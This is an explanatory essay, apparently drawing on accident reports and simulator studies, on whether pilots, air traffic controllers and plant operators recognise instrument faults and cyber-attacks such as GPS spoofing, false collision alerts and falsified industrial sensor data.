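Idle power looked right for the first 75 seconds because the aircraft had started above the glide path and the crew needed to lose height and speed together. The early sign of trouble was that the power did not increase again, and people find it very hard to notice that something has not happened. The Dutch Safety Board could not fully explain why the crew missed the problem in the last 25 seconds, when many signs of it were visible. They were still working through a landing checklist that they should have finished by 1,000 feet, and the captain had just asked the third pilot to warn the cabin crew.

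The crew had detected the original fault. The captain's display showed −8 feet, false landing-gear warnings had sounded several times, and the crew talked about the radio altimeter more than a minute before the stall warning. But nothing in their manuals or training connected the altimeter with engine power, so they had no way of knowing that the −8 feet reading and the word RETARD were part of the same problem.

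When the control columns shook to warn of a stall, the first officer began pushing the thrust levers forward within a second. The captain took over the controls, and the autothrottle, which was still on, pulled the levers back to idle. Nobody pushed them fully forward until nine seconds after the warning began, which was too late to recover from the stall, and nine people died, including all three pilots.

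### The wrong mode

The mode message RETARD was on both pilots' displays for nearly the whole descent, but the voice recorder picked up no mention of it. The Dutch Safety Board cites research from the 1990s that found pilots don't actively look at mode messages. Turkish Airlines required its pilots to call out every mode change, but some said in interviews they only checked the changes silently.

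A pilot who is mistaken about which mode the automation is in will misjudge what it is about to do, even if every part of it works. The result may be an automation surprise, in which the automation does something its user did not expect or does nothing when the user expected it to act. On July 6, 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777, struck a seawall at San Francisco, and three of the 307 people aboard died. The NTSB's 2014 report on the accident, *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall*, describes a crew who thought the autothrottle was controlling their speed when it was not.

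The aircraft was too high, so at about 1,600 feet the pilot flying selected a mode that he expected to bring it down faster. The automation began a climb instead, because he had already set a higher altitude in case he had to abandon the landing. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle. That put the autothrottle into a mode called HOLD, in which it leaves the levers where they are and does not control speed. The word HOLD appeared on the displays, but none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change.

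At 500 feet the airspeed was 137 knots, exactly what the crew wanted, and the aircraft was only slightly above the correct path. A glance at either would have been reassuring. But the engines were at idle and the speed was still dropping. At about 200 feet the crew realised that they were too low and too slow. They did not begin to abort the landing until they were below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer climb away in time.

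The NTSB blamed the crew's handling of the descent and poor monitoring of airspeed, but it also found that Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training had not explained the autothrottle's behaviour well enough. In its ordinary speed mode, the autothrottle would have added power, so a pilot who had seen it do so on hundreds of approaches had little reason to suspect that it would behave differently this time.

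### Alarms without an explanation

A loud alert makes the crew aware that something is wrong, but not necessarily what. Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 with 228 people aboard, was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at night on June 1, 2009. The captain had left two copilots in charge while he rested. According to the BEA's *Final Report* (2012), the official French investigation, ice crystals blocked the Pitot probes, which measure airspeed, and the speed readings temporarily disagreed.

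At 02:10:05 the autopilot disconnected with a visual and an audible warning, followed by the autothrust. The flying pilot took the controls at once. Eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, his colleague correctly said that they had lost the speeds. Both men had practised the procedure for unreliable airspeed in a simulator within the previous six months, but the BEA found that the crew never connected the missing speeds with it.

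The flying pilot had meanwhile pulled the nose up, and the aircraft was climbing and losing speed. The left airspeed display was wrong for only 29 seconds. All three displayed speeds agreed again by about 02:11:06, but the stall warning had been sounding since 02:10:51, and the pilot kept pulling back. The captain returned to the cockpit at around 02:11:42. Within seconds, the speeds became invalid and the stall warning stopped, even though the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute.

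The warning had stopped because the measured airspeed was so low that the computers rejected the data they needed to detect a stall. About half a minute later, the pilot at the controls correctly lowered the nose. The speeds became valid again, and the stall warning came back on. From the cockpit, pulling up would have seemed to stop the warning and pushing down to trigger it. The crew never identified the stall, and the aircraft hit the sea at 02:14:28, killing everyone aboard.

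The crew of Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, also knew at once that something was wrong. As the aircraft left Jakarta on October 29, 2018, the captain's column shook with a false stall warning and the two pilots' speed readings disagreed. Soon afterwards, a flight-control function called MCAS began pushing the nose down because the single sensor it relied on gave a wrong reading of the angle between the wings and the airflow. The captain countered the movement more than 20 times while the first officer searched the handbook. But Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals, so they didn't know it existed. The aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people aboard.

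The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 were better informed, because Boeing had issued a bulletin after the first crash. When the same thing happened to them on March 10, 2019, they identified the fault well enough to switch off the electric trim, through which MCAS moved the nose, about 35 seconds after MCAS first acted. But they were flying too fast to correct the trim by hand. They appear to have switched the electric trim back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people aboard were killed.

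### The flights that landed

Most of these crews appear in investigation reports because they failed to notice or understand a problem in time, but other crews had met the same faults and landed. The engine that failed on China Airlines 006 had lost power at cruising altitude on two flights in the previous four days, and both times the crew restarted it at a lower altitude and flew on. On the Turkish Airlines 737, the false height reading had also triggered the RETARD mode on February 23 and 24, and those crews switched off the affected automation and landed safely. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew flying the same aircraft stopped MCAS by cutting off the electric trim.

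Like the Royal Majesty case, these accidents can't show how often crews miss a malfunction, because almost nobody counted the crews who coped. Data recorded on the Turkish Airlines 737 showed 148 false radio heights over ten months and 1,143 flights, and pilots never reported most of them. Even the crews of February 23 and 24 did not write up what had happened. Boeing's figures list 12 reports of false heights triggering the RETARD mode on this family of 737s between 1999 and early July 2009. One crash in 12 reports overstates the true rate because so many events went unreported, but we can't say by how much.

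A fault can be hard to notice even if other crews have landed safely with it. The Dutch Safety Board learned of four similar incidents after the accident, and in all of them the aircraft was already on the glide path in a stable approach. Idle power would have stood out at that point, but the crew of flight 1951 expected it. The later crews may also have heard about the crash. In 2004, Boeing had reviewed two cases in which the false height triggered the RETARD mode and decided that they were not a safety problem, partly because it believed pilots had enough warnings to step in.

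Accident reports are also weak evidence of what a crew saw. Flight recorders store instrument measurements but don't record where the pilots were looking. On China Airlines 006, the voice recorder kept only the last 30 minutes and continued running until after landing, so it recorded over the entire event. The NTSB had to use the flight data and the crew's statements to work out what had held the captain's attention. The captain remembered exceeding the aircraft's maximum speed twice during the dive, but the reliable speed data show that he never did.

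## Do pilots and air traffic controllers recognise an attack on their instruments?

The crew of the Turkish Airlines 737 saw a false height because an altimeter was faulty. The cockpit would have looked the same if an attacker had caused the reading. Gontar, Homans and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Are pilots prepared for a cyber-attack?* that there had not yet been a significant attack on a civil aircraft, so there were no accident reports of attacks to learn from. Researchers have used simulators instead, which let them count the pilots who cope as well as those who don't. In these experiments, pilots often noticed that something was wrong, but hardly any suspected an attack unless they had been told to expect one.

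### Why an attack is harder to diagnose than a fault

When a hydraulic system leaks, pilots get a low-pressure alert, perhaps followed by a low-fluid alert. They can look up a procedure and work out how the leak will affect the rest of the flight, for example by making the flaps move slowly. Gontar and colleagues contrast this with an attack, in which pilots don't know which readings to believe, whether any checklist applies or whether another problem is about to follow. An attacker who knows the procedures can also trigger the response they want by showing the crew the indications that call for it.

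Stefano Grazioli developed a model of how people detect deception, though he was studying online shoppers. For Grazioli (2004), in *Where did they go wrong?*, 80 MBA students visited either a genuine commercial website or a copy containing six deceptions, such as forged praise from respected sources. Gontar and colleagues apply his model to the cockpit. It has four steps:

1. A cue conflicts with what the person expects. A pilot on approach might notice that the forward speed and the rate of descent don't fit the angle of the path to the runway.
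2. The person thinks of hypotheses that could explain the conflict.
3. The person tests each hypothesis against a standard drawn from their own field.
4. The person combines the hypotheses that survive into an overall judgment of whether the information is deceptive.

Detection happens at the first step and diagnosis at the other three. A pilot who doesn't think of an attack at the second step can't test for one at the third, and even with careful reasoning will settle on the best of the remaining explanations, which is usually a fault. Shoppers seem to have a similar problem. *Deception on the Internet*, which builds partly on Grazioli's work, found that people paid attention to the clues that a website was deceptive but could not evaluate and combine them. The paper concludes that they lacked knowledge rather than ability.

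Even a pilot who considers an attack has good reason, by Bayes' rule, to think a fault is more likely. Suppose faults in an instrument are 1,000 times as common as attacks on it, and an odd reading is equally likely under either. The odds are then 1,000 to 1 in favour of a fault. If the pilot sees a second oddity that is 50 times as likely under an attack, the odds still favour a fault by 20 to 1. If a pilot gives attacks a probability of zero, no evidence can change that estimate.

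### A glideslope that looked normal

For *A View from the Cockpit* (2020), Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues tested 30 pilots who were qualified on the Airbus A320 or had been in the past few years. Each pilot flew alone on a desktop simulator, with an experimenter pressing buttons on request. They flew one practice flight, then three flights that each included an attack. The pilots knew that the study was about cyber-attacks on aircraft systems, but not what they would see or when.

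On one flight the attack affected the glideslope, the radio guidance that shows pilots whether they are above or below the correct path to the runway. The instrument looked normal and no alarm sounded, but the path it showed was about 350 feet too high and ended far down the runway. All 30 pilots eventually noticed. Twenty-six abandoned the landing and climbed away, on average about 930 feet above the ground and 1.1 miles from the touchdown point. At a normal rate of descent, they had a little over a minute left before touchdown. The other four realised they were too high, but could see well enough to correct their path and land.

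Many pilots said that everything had seemed fine until they could see the lights beside the runway. These lights show two red and two white when an aircraft is on the correct path, and four white when it is too high. Smith and colleagues had expected pilots to notice the problem when they came out of the cloud at around 1,000 feet, so the average of 930 feet probably depended as much on the weather as on the pilots' alertness. In thick fog, the lights would have appeared much later. Some pilots said that a false path ending short of the runway would be far more dangerous, because the approach might look normal until it was almost over.

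Pilots could notice the problem without knowing what it was. Eight decided that only the glideslope was wrong and kept using the left-right guidance from the same landing system. Eleven could not identify the fault precisely, so they stopped using the whole system and used satellite navigation or radar guidance from air traffic control instead. Six flew the next approach by eye, and one used a different radio beacon. Three of the 26 needed a third approach, but everyone landed safely.

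### Alarms about nothing

The collision-avoidance system on an airliner gives two kinds of alert. A traffic advisory warns the pilots that another aircraft is close. A resolution advisory instructs them to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed, and they must obey within seconds. On another of the simulator flights, the system kept reporting aircraft that weren't there. Most of the pilots worked out that the alerts were false. They said they would normally get at most one resolution advisory a year, and that the controllers could not see the reported aircraft.

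Pilots nevertheless obeyed an average of four or five orders before they did anything about the system. No checklist exists for false collision alerts, so they had to improvise. Twenty-six lowered the alert level, which stopped the orders but not the advisories. Eleven of these then switched the system to standby, which turns it off. Six pilots also took avoiding action of their own, such as climbing above their planned altitude, and two turned back to the airport they had left.

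On the remaining flight, a false alarm at about 500 feet warned the pilots to pull up to avoid hitting the ground. Twenty abandoned their first approach, most within 100 feet of hearing the alarm, and described the decision as automatic. Of the ten who landed, seven had recognised the alarm as false, and five of those said the good weather had let them ignore it. Eleven pilots turned the warning system off on their second approach, and another did so on a third.

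| What the crew saw or heard | First reaction | Later reaction | Pilots who felt less safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal-looking guidance, aircraft about 350 feet too high | 26 of 30 went around | 25 of these would not trust the glideslope again | 19 of 30 |
| Collision alerts with no other aircraft nearby | Nearly all obeyed the orders | 26 lowered the alert level, 11 of them to standby | 28 of 30 |
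| Terrain alarm at a safe height | 20 of 30 went around | 12 switched the system off | 14 of 30 |

Smith and colleagues rated the false collision alerts the most harmful of the three attacks and the terrain alarms the least. Pilots also took longest to identify the collision alerts as an attack. The glideslope attack set off no alarm, so most pilots stopped following the glideslope only about a minute before landing, but they then had other ways to find the runway. The false alarms got pilots' attention at once, but most pilots first climbed or descended unnecessarily, and many then disabled a system that guards against real aircraft or real hills. Turning it off was a sensible response to constant interruption, but an attacker can rely on that response even after the crew has stopped believing the alarms.

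Smith and colleagues think that crews should handle a fault and an attack in much the same way. Their glideslope result supports this, since the pilots only had to know that the guidance was wrong, and the reason made no difference to the landing. I expect the argument to fail where an attacker can also falsify the backup, because a pilot who switches to a second system after a fault assumes that the two won't fail together, and that assumption is reasonable for faults but not for attacks.

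The pilots in the experiment were probably more alert to attacks than usual, because they had volunteered for a study of cyber-attacks and so already had that explanation in mind. Every pilot also met the attacks in the same order, so the earlier ones may have affected how they dealt with the later ones. However, they had no second pilot to share the work, and 26 of the 30 felt at least somewhat limited by the simulator.

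### An ambiguous warning

Gontar and colleagues had 22 pilots fly a simulator by hand on an approach to Munich, using a needle that pointed to a radio beacon. To hide the experiment's purpose, they told the pilots it was about cockpit design. The pilots had to turn left 3.8 nautical miles before the beacon. For half of them, the needle swung round about 8 miles before the beacon, as it normally does when an aircraft passes over the beacon.

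The experiment had four conditions, with or without an attack and with or without a warning. Each pilot flew the approach once with a warning and once without. An air traffic controller gave the warning, saying that "your aircraft could be under a cyber-attack that might have compromised your systems". The controller then ruled out further radio contact, so the pilots could not ask questions. The warning was deliberately vague. It was also slightly misleading when there was an attack, because the false signal came from the beacon on the ground and the aircraft's own systems were fine.

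| Condition | Mean workload (0–100) | Pilots who turned at the right place |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, no warning | 24 | 11 of 11 |
| No attack, false warning | 37 | 8 of 11 |
| Attack, true warning | 42 | 7 of 10 |
| Attack, no warning | 49 | 4 of 10 |

Six of the ten pilots who received no warning of the attack turned too early. They believed they had passed the beacon, which is what the needle showed. According to Gontar and colleagues, the pilots did not consider a cyber-attack when they tried to solve the problem. In Grazioli's terms, they had an ordinary hypothesis that fully explained the needle's reading, so they had little reason to look for another.

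The attack also changed where pilots looked during the 25 seconds after it began. With no attack and no warning, they gave about 60% of their attention to the basic instruments for speed, height and attitude. This fell to 35% when an attack came without a warning, as pilots turned to the navigation displays, and to 39% when there was a false warning. Pilots under attack also spent less time on the displays that show whether the aircraft's systems are working properly, although the researchers had expected them to spend more. A pilot trying to work out what is wrong with one instrument may therefore be slower to notice trouble elsewhere.

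Trust in the aircraft's systems averaged 5.5 out of 7 when there was no attack or warning, and 4.0 when there was an attack but no warning. Warnings made no significant difference to trust, but true warnings reduced workload and false ones increased it.

The true warning seems to have helped three more pilots in ten turn correctly, while the false one misled three in eleven. These differences are too small to be statistically reliable. If they held in general, and if all wrong turns were equally bad, such a warning would do more good than harm only when at least about half of all warnings were true. When attacks are rare, far fewer than half of even a very good detector's warnings would be true, as with the monitor in the earlier example.

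The effect of the attack itself is also uncertain, because the two groups differed in experience as well as in what the needle did. The pilots under attack averaged about 6,060 hours of flying and the others about 950. Greater experience should have helped the attacked group, though airline pilots who normally fly with the autopilot may be out of practice at following a needle by hand. The test that found more wrong turns under attack (p = 0.04) also treated each pilot's two flights as unrelated, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

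### Checks that caught false data

Researchers at the German Aerospace Center also misled airline pilots about the purpose of the experiment, this time in a full replica of an A320 cockpit. The attacks included the false satellite-navigation signals covered in *IACT Project* and several kinds of false or missing flight data. An airline pilot acted as captain on each of seven simulated flights from Munich to Hanover, and a member of staff flew as co-pilot on six of them. Some attacks went undetected, and no pilot blamed a cyber-attack for anything that happened.

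Whether crews rejected false information depended heavily on what kind it was. Before take-off, seven crews received an updated load sheet, which gives the aircraft's weight and balance, with false figures. Six accepted it. With those figures entered, the nose began to rise too early during the take-off run. Pilots often receive several updates before a flight, so another one would not have looked odd, although some said that in real life they would have looked into such a large change. Both crews who received a false route change rejected it, because route changes have to go through air traffic control.

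On two flights the navigation computer froze, the map disappeared and the autopilot disconnected. The crews noticed immediately, and although they mistook the problem for the kind of computer failure they had practised in training, their response worked.

Six crews flew an approach whose stored path would have reached the ground about half a mile before the runway. Low cloud hid the runway. Five crews caught the error by comparing their height with the height printed on the approach chart. The sixth did not compare them, and abandoned the landing only when it reached the minimum height and could not see the runway.

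Seven flights are too few to give reliable rates, but the successful crews caught the false data through a routine check against a chart or with a controller, without needing to suspect anyone. The crews missed the false load sheet because they had no easy way to check it against another source.

### Students whose instruments disagreed

In *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment* (2025), Durieux, Taylor and colleagues put 30 student pilots in a moving simulator set up as a Cessna 172, a small training aircraft. On one flight, false distances and headings led towards the wrong airport. On another, the students approached Tampa in poor visibility while their main display showed too high an airspeed and steered them towards the wrong one of two parallel runways. On a short flight from Daytona Beach, the displayed airspeed fell to zero. None of this triggered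 an alarm, and there was no air traffic controller to notice the deviation.

The students took 46.7 seconds on average to respond. Beginners averaged 52 seconds, those with a private licence 47, and those with a commercial licence or instructor rating 42. At first, they all appeared to assume that a radio or navigation instrument had failed. The more experienced students were more likely to call someone on the radio when they were unsure, but they also generally failed to recognise spoofing.

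The paper reports that experience had a highly significant effect on response time (F = 221.90), but that figure appears to be a mistake. Comparing the three average times with the numbers 1, 2 and 3 that label the levels of experience gives exactly the same figure. That comparison shows only that the times, which average 47 seconds, are much larger than the labels, which average 2. The ten-second difference between beginners and advanced students may be real, but this test provides no evidence for it.

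Assuming at first that an instrument has failed is also less of an error than it sounds. Aircraft normally measure airspeed with probes in the airflow, as on Air France 447, while satellite navigation supplies only speed over the ground. False satellite signals would not ordinarily make the airspeed indicator read zero, but a blocked probe might. Durieux and colleagues nevertheless counted students on these two flights as failing if they believed the airspeed indicator had broken and followed the wrong procedure. Some of those students had made a reasonable diagnosis, even if they then ignored other instruments that were working.

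The simulator could not falsify the map display either, so the map kept showing the aircraft's true position. On the flight to the wrong airport, a student could discover the deception just by comparing the map with the main display, whereas a thorough spoofer might have falsified the map too. An observer with a stopwatch estimated that the students gave about 71% of their attention to the main display and related readings.

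Durieux and colleagues also coded the students' behaviour for signs of cognitive bias. They found confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already thinks, at every level of experience. But a single analyst did all the coding, using unvalidated categories, and the researchers call these results exploratory. An observer can't easily tell whether a student who keeps troubleshooting a radio is biased or is starting with the most likely cause.

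### Air traffic controllers

Controllers can help a crew whose instruments are wrong if their own screens are right. Nystad, Simensen and Raspotnig (2021) studied what happens when the controllers' screens show false information in *Investigating operative cybersecurity awareness in air traffic control*. Five licensed controllers from Avinor, which runs Norway's air traffic control, talked through scenarios in an online exercise. Nystad's (2023) slides, *The operator's role in cybersecurity*, describe what they saw.

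After a warm-up with normal traffic, one aircraft showed inaccurate data and a radar failed in an unrelated sector. Next, three aircraft showed clearly wrong altitudes. In the last scenario, two aircraft jumped back to earlier positions, another appeared twice, and false lines predicted where aircraft were heading. Finally, a message and a picture from the intruders appeared on the screen.

The controllers did not suspect an attack until this last scenario. They had never experienced one, so they had nothing to compare the earlier events with. Those events were also weak evidence of an attack, since radars and data links sometimes fail without one. The intruders' announcement would be hard to explain any other way, but an attacker who wanted to stay hidden would presumably not make one.

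Once the controllers suspected an attack, they changed their plans and concentrated on enabling aircraft to land on their own. This is a reason not to handle faults and attacks alike. Controllers who think one radar has failed can rely on the others, but if they suspect an intruder, they may want aircraft to depend as little as possible on what their screens show.

We can't tell from an online discussion among five people how often working controllers would miss an attack. There is still little research on controllers, although eight have since taken part in the half-day training described in *Fake Aircraft, Real Threats* (2026).

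### Interference outside the simulator

Crews now encounter interference with satellite navigation on real flights as well as in experiments. Some of it is jamming, which drowns out the real signals, and some is spoofing. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents airlines, estimated that there were 59 losses of GPS per 1,000 flights in 2025, or about one for every 17 flights, up from 31 per 1,000 in 2022, according to The Hitavada's *Rising GPS interference incidents a concern* (2025). IATA figures in Engineering News' *IATA highlights current significant threats to civil aviation* (2026) show that jamming incidents rose 67% and spoofing incidents rose 193% between 2023 and 2025.

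These figures don't show a consistent trend. A year earlier, Nigerian NewsDirect (2025) quoted IATA's director general, Willie Walsh, as saying that spoofing incidents had risen by 500% between 2023 and 2024, which means six times as many. An increase of 193% means only about three times as many. Either spoofing halved in 2025 or IATA was counting different things, which seems more likely.

Reporting rules also affect the counts. GPS World's *IATA sounds alarm over rising GNSS interference* gives an Indian government total of 1,951 cases of interference between November 2023 and November 2025, but the count began only when the regulator ordered airlines to report them. IATA's estimate of GPS losses comes from flight data, so it can include losses that the crew overlooked. Incident reports can't include those losses, so the more plausible a spoofer keeps the display, the less likely the crew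 is to report the incident.

These totals don't show what crews noticed first, how long they took, or whether they thought of spoofing before somebody suggested it. An industry working group of 950 people run by OPSGROUP (2024), including hundreds of commercial pilots, reported significant concern about safety. Walsh has called interference "an operational vigilance issue for pilots", but pilots can't easily be vigilant if they don't know what to look for.

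Even a crew that suspects interference may not be able to tell whether it is jamming or spoofing. An expert quoted by Aerospace Innovations explains that near the edge of a jammer's range, the interference may be strong enough to disrupt a receiver but too weak to disable it. The receiver can then give a false position instead of no position, as it would under spoofing. In either case, the crew would probably respond immediately by switching from satellite navigation to another method.

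The spread of interference has made an attack a more plausible explanation than it used to be. If attacks became 1,000 times as common relative to faults as in the earlier example, a pilot with an ambiguous reading would have as much reason to suspect spoofing as a broken receiver. The experiments with airline pilots all date from 2020 or earlier, so crews today may think of spoofing more readily than the pilots tested did, at least when the satellite position looks wrong. It is much less clear that experience with interference would help with a false load sheet or a false glideslope, which most crews have still never had reason to suspect.

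## Do plant operators notice an attack on an industrial process?

Pilots following a false glideslope could eventually see the runway lights and discover that the instrument was wrong. Operators of a waterworks, refinery or power station usually can't check their instruments by looking, because they sit in a control room, often far from the pumps and pipes, and know the plant mainly through data.

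In a water tank, for example, a sensor measures the level and sends the reading to a controller, a small industrial computer that runs a pump to keep the level near a target. The controller passes the reading to the control room, where a screen shows it as a number, a trend line or a picture of a half-full tank. Software sounds an alarm if the reading crosses a preset limit. The operator's commands travel back along the same route.

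The number, the trend line and the alarm therefore all depend on one measurement. If an attacker falsifies it on the way to the control room, the number and trend line remain consistent and the alarm does not sound, just as the position alarm did not sound on the Royal Majesty. Operators then need evidence from another source, such as a gauge on the tank itself, a colleague in the field, an odd noise or a customer who has lost water.

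Arithmetic can also expose a false figure. In a tank with straight sides,

rise in level per hour = (flow in − flow out) / area of the tank

If 30 cubic metres of water an hour flow into a tank with a base of 50 square metres and 20 flow out, the level should rise by 20 centimetres an hour. If the display shows a steady level, either one of the three figures is wrong or the tank is leaking. An attacker who wants to stay hidden therefore has to keep the figures consistent. This calculation can help an operator notice a problem, but it hardly helps them tell an attack from a leak or a worn flow meter.

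### What the operators saw

Few publicly documented attacks have disturbed an industrial process, and even fewer have a published account of what the operators first thought. The table compares six attacks. Times are counted from the first effect on the plant, except at the Polish heat plant, where they are counted from the first data theft.

| Incident | What operators could see | First explanation | Time until recognised | What revealed the attack |
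|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maroochy Shire sewage system, Australia, 2000 | Pumps stopping, alarms missing, stations out of contact | Faults in a new control system | Weeks | An engineer studied the messages between stations |
| Stuxnet, Iran, discovered in 2010 | Normal readings, while centrifuges kept failing | Equipment trouble | More than a year | A foreign security company found the program |
| Ukraine's power grid, 2015 | A cursor moving by itself, then power cuts | An intruder | Almost at once | The operators' own screens |
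| Triton, Saudi Arabia, 2017 | Two unexpected plant shutdowns | An equipment fault | About two months | The investigation of the second shutdown |
| Dam at Bremanger, Norway, 2025 | A valve fully open | Not reported | Nearly four hours | The owner found unauthorised access |
| Large heat and power plant, Poland, 2025 | No interruption to the heat supply | Nothing to explain | About nine months | Security software blocked a destructive program |

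Stuxnet is the clearest example of a falsified-data attack. It damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site. *Investigating Cyber Threats in a Nuclear Power Plant* (Adams, Murchison and Bruneau, 2019) describes how it also took over the control-room displays and imitated normal operation. The Iranians blamed the equipment for the malfunctions for more than a year, according to *Why do cybersecurity organizations refuse to identify control system cyber incidents?* (Eilts and Lynn, 2026), a column written with the control-systems engineer Joe Weiss. The staff therefore knew that centrifuges were failing, but the false readings hid what had happened to the machines just before they broke, so bad parts or bad handling seemed the likely causes.

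At Maroochy Shire and in the Triton case, people could see the effects of the attacks but blamed the equipment, which delayed the correct diagnosis. A former contractor attacked the control system at Maroochy Shire, spilling hundreds of thousands of litres of raw sewage into parks and waterways. The system was new, so early faults seemed the obvious explanation. In the Triton case, named after the malicious program, intruders had got into the system that shuts a petrochemical plant down when it becomes dangerous. That system stopped the plant in June 2017, and the first investigation found only an equipment fault. It stopped the plant again in August, and this time investigators found the intruders.

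The Ukrainian operators noticed the attack on their power grid. *Human Detection of Attacks Against Cyber-Physical Systems*, a doctoral thesis (Hewlett, 2020), cites informal reports that a controller watched the cursor move on its own on his screen just before the power failed. Circuit breakers opened one after another, which a broken mouse would not explain. The operators knew what was happening but couldn't stop it, and about 225,000 customers lost power for up to six hours.

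These cases probably make recognition look quicker than it is, because the table can't include attacks that everyone still believes were faults. People also mistake accidents for attacks. In February 2021, officials in Oldsmar, Florida, announced that a hacker had tried to poison the town's water. Eilts and Lynn call the event operator error, and the FBI later said it could not confirm that anyone had broken in.

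### Norway and Poland

On April 7, 2025, intruders opened a valve at a dam in Bremanger, in western Norway. According to the dam's technical manager, quoted in Anadolu Agency's *Norway security service says pro-Russian hackers behind dam sabotage* (2025), the valve was on a pipe that keeps a minimum flow in the river, and opening it released 497 litres a second more than that minimum. The riverbed could have carried 20,000 litres a second, according to WaterISAC's *Threat Actors’ Breach of Norwegian Dam Cause Valve to Open* (2025), so the extra water took up about 2.5% of its capacity and hurt nobody. Some accounts, including Insurance Journal's *Norway Spy Chief Blames Russian Hackers for Dam Sabotage in April* (2025), describe a flood gate instead of a valve.

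The company that owns the dam detected the intrusion itself and informed the authorities three days later, according to ThaiCERT's *Hackers Breach Norwegian Dam, Open Water Valves for 4 Hours* (2025). The hackers had made little effort to hide. A video of the control panel, marked with the name of a pro-Russian group, appeared on Telegram on the day of the attack, and the head of Norway's security service thought such attacks were meant to cause fear. Yet the valve stayed open for nearly four hours. A look at the panel at any point in those hours might have revealed the open valve, so the delay may reflect how often anybody looked.

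A physical effect can be harder to overlook. In December 2024, hackers probably broke into the controls of a small Danish waterworks, according to CFCS, Denmark's cyber-security centre. High pressure burst a pipe, some customers had no water for hours, and the attack was soon discovered.

The Polish attacks, on December 29, 2025, were larger. They hit more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer and a large heat and power plant, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) from CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency team. Help Net Security's *Poland’s energy control systems were breached through exposed VPN access* (2026) reports that the farms kept generating electricity, but grid operators could no longer monitor or control them remotely.

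Poland was having snowstorms and a cold spell at the time, so losing contact with one wind farm would not have seemed unusual to the person looking after it. Losing contact with 30 at once would have been much harder to blame on the weather, but only someone who could see all the farms would have known that it had happened.

The heat plant supplies almost half a million customers. Intruders had been stealing its data since March 2025, according to The Hacker News' *CERT Polska Details Coordinated Cyber Attacks on 30+ Wind and Solar Farms* (2026). When they tried to destroy files nine months later, security software detected and blocked the attempt, and the heat supply never stopped. Until then, even attentive operators watching temperatures and pressures may have had nothing to notice, because the theft affected computers but not the heating process.

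In August 2026, CERT Polska (2026) disclosed that the attackers had hit a second heat and power plant in the same month as the first. They stopped a turbine at the plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, according to Money.pl's *Tak zatrzymali turbinę w polskiej elektrociepłowni. Pierwszy taki atak. Jest raport* (2026). Any operator would notice a stopped turbine, but turbines also stop for ordinary reasons, and CERT Polska needed more than three months to work out how this attack had happened.

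Even specialists disagreed about who was responsible. CERT Polska blamed a group with links to Russia's security service, the FSB, and the UK and the EU did the same in July 2026, according to SC Media's *UK and EU attribute Poland power grid attack to Russia's FSB* (2026). Two security companies, ESET and Dragos, had pointed with moderate confidence to a different Russian group. Once operators know that somebody is interfering, they should reconsider what they trust, even if they don't know who it is.

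### One crew at a simulated reactor

Adams and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories studied what operators do when only some of their indicators are false. They recruited two nuclear operators to work in a full-scale control room replica at Idaho National Laboratory. One acted as supervisor, choosing the procedures and reading out instructions, and the other checked the plant and worked the controls.

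The study concentrated on six simulated emergencies in which the reactor lost cooling water. In three of them, two valves that should have been closed opened over 20 seconds and let water at full reactor pressure into pipework not built for that pressure. In the other three, a relief valve stuck open, as one did at Three Mile Island in 1979. Each type of emergency ran once with true indications and twice with some indicators falsely showing normal conditions. Unrelated malfunctions between these emergencies kept the crew from learning what to expect.

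The researchers predicted that false indications would make the plant less safe, increase the crew's workload and lower the crew's ratings of their own performance. The results supported none of these predictions. The reactor core had enough cooling in every run, and neither workload nor self-rated performance differed significantly between true and false indications. In the scenario with the opened valves, the crew rated their workload higher with true indications, probably because that run came first and they were still getting used to the panels.

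The crew noticed and remarked that some indicators were not responding to their actions as they should have. When they discussed one scenario afterwards, still unaware of the study's purpose, they joked that "it could be a cyber-attack", but they didn't pursue the idea. They explained that their job was to keep the plant safe by following procedures, and that diagnosis comes after the plant is stable. On the first day they had tried to work out what was wrong with the plant, but after that they went back to following the procedures, as they would at work.

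Following the procedure is a sensible way to handle false data if the procedure relies on several indicators and the attacker has falsified only some of them. A crew can cool a reactor without knowing why it is losing water. But if false data leads a crew to the wrong procedure, they may follow it just as faithfully. In slides on the study, Adams (2019) proposes testing this next.

Four safe runs with false indications are very weak evidence that such attacks fail. Suppose false indications would leave the core without enough cooling in one run out of three, which would be a disastrous rate for a reactor. All four runs would still end safely about one time in five, or (2/3)⁴. The evidence is even weaker than this calculation suggests, because it assumes the runs were independent and the same two people took part in all of them.

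The plant's safety is also weak evidence of what the operators noticed. Adams found from the simulator's logs that in some runs automatic protection had acted before the operators did. Eye tracking showed the operators looking near the false displays, but they may not have taken in what was there.

Practice could also have offset any harm from the false indications, because the crew saw them after the true ones. They saw the true indications on the first day, when the simulator was unfamiliar and they were trying to diagnose each fault. By the time they saw the false ones, they had more practice and a different strategy. On the other hand, a real crew might have found the contradictions sooner. The two operators said that a normal crew has five members, and they had nobody out in the plant to read a local gauge.

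### Students at a water plant

Hewlett tested more people, but none were plant operators. In her first experiment, 47 students each spent 22 minutes looking after a small working model of a water plant, in which pumps moved water between two tanks. Every 30 seconds they wrote down the level in one tank, which they could read from a screen or by walking about 1.5 metres to the tank. They also answered emails on a laptop. Nobody told them to expect attacks, but the system was attacked four times, for 40 seconds each time.

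Seventy per cent of participants noticed at least one of the four attacks, and no one noticed more than three. The share who noticed varied with what the attack changed. It was 54% when the pump stopped and the displayed level froze, 27% when the display froze but the water kept moving, and 10% when the display repeated earlier readings. These figures leave out six people whose observations Hewlett could not match to a particular attack.

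Looking at the tank would have shown that the display was frozen, but only 13 of the 47 ever got up to look. The pump stopping may have been easier to notice because the sound changed, even though Hewlett played a recording of running pumps to mask it. The short attacks also made the task hard, because at most two of the half-minute readings could fall within 40 seconds, and no one can tell from a single reading that a level has stopped moving.

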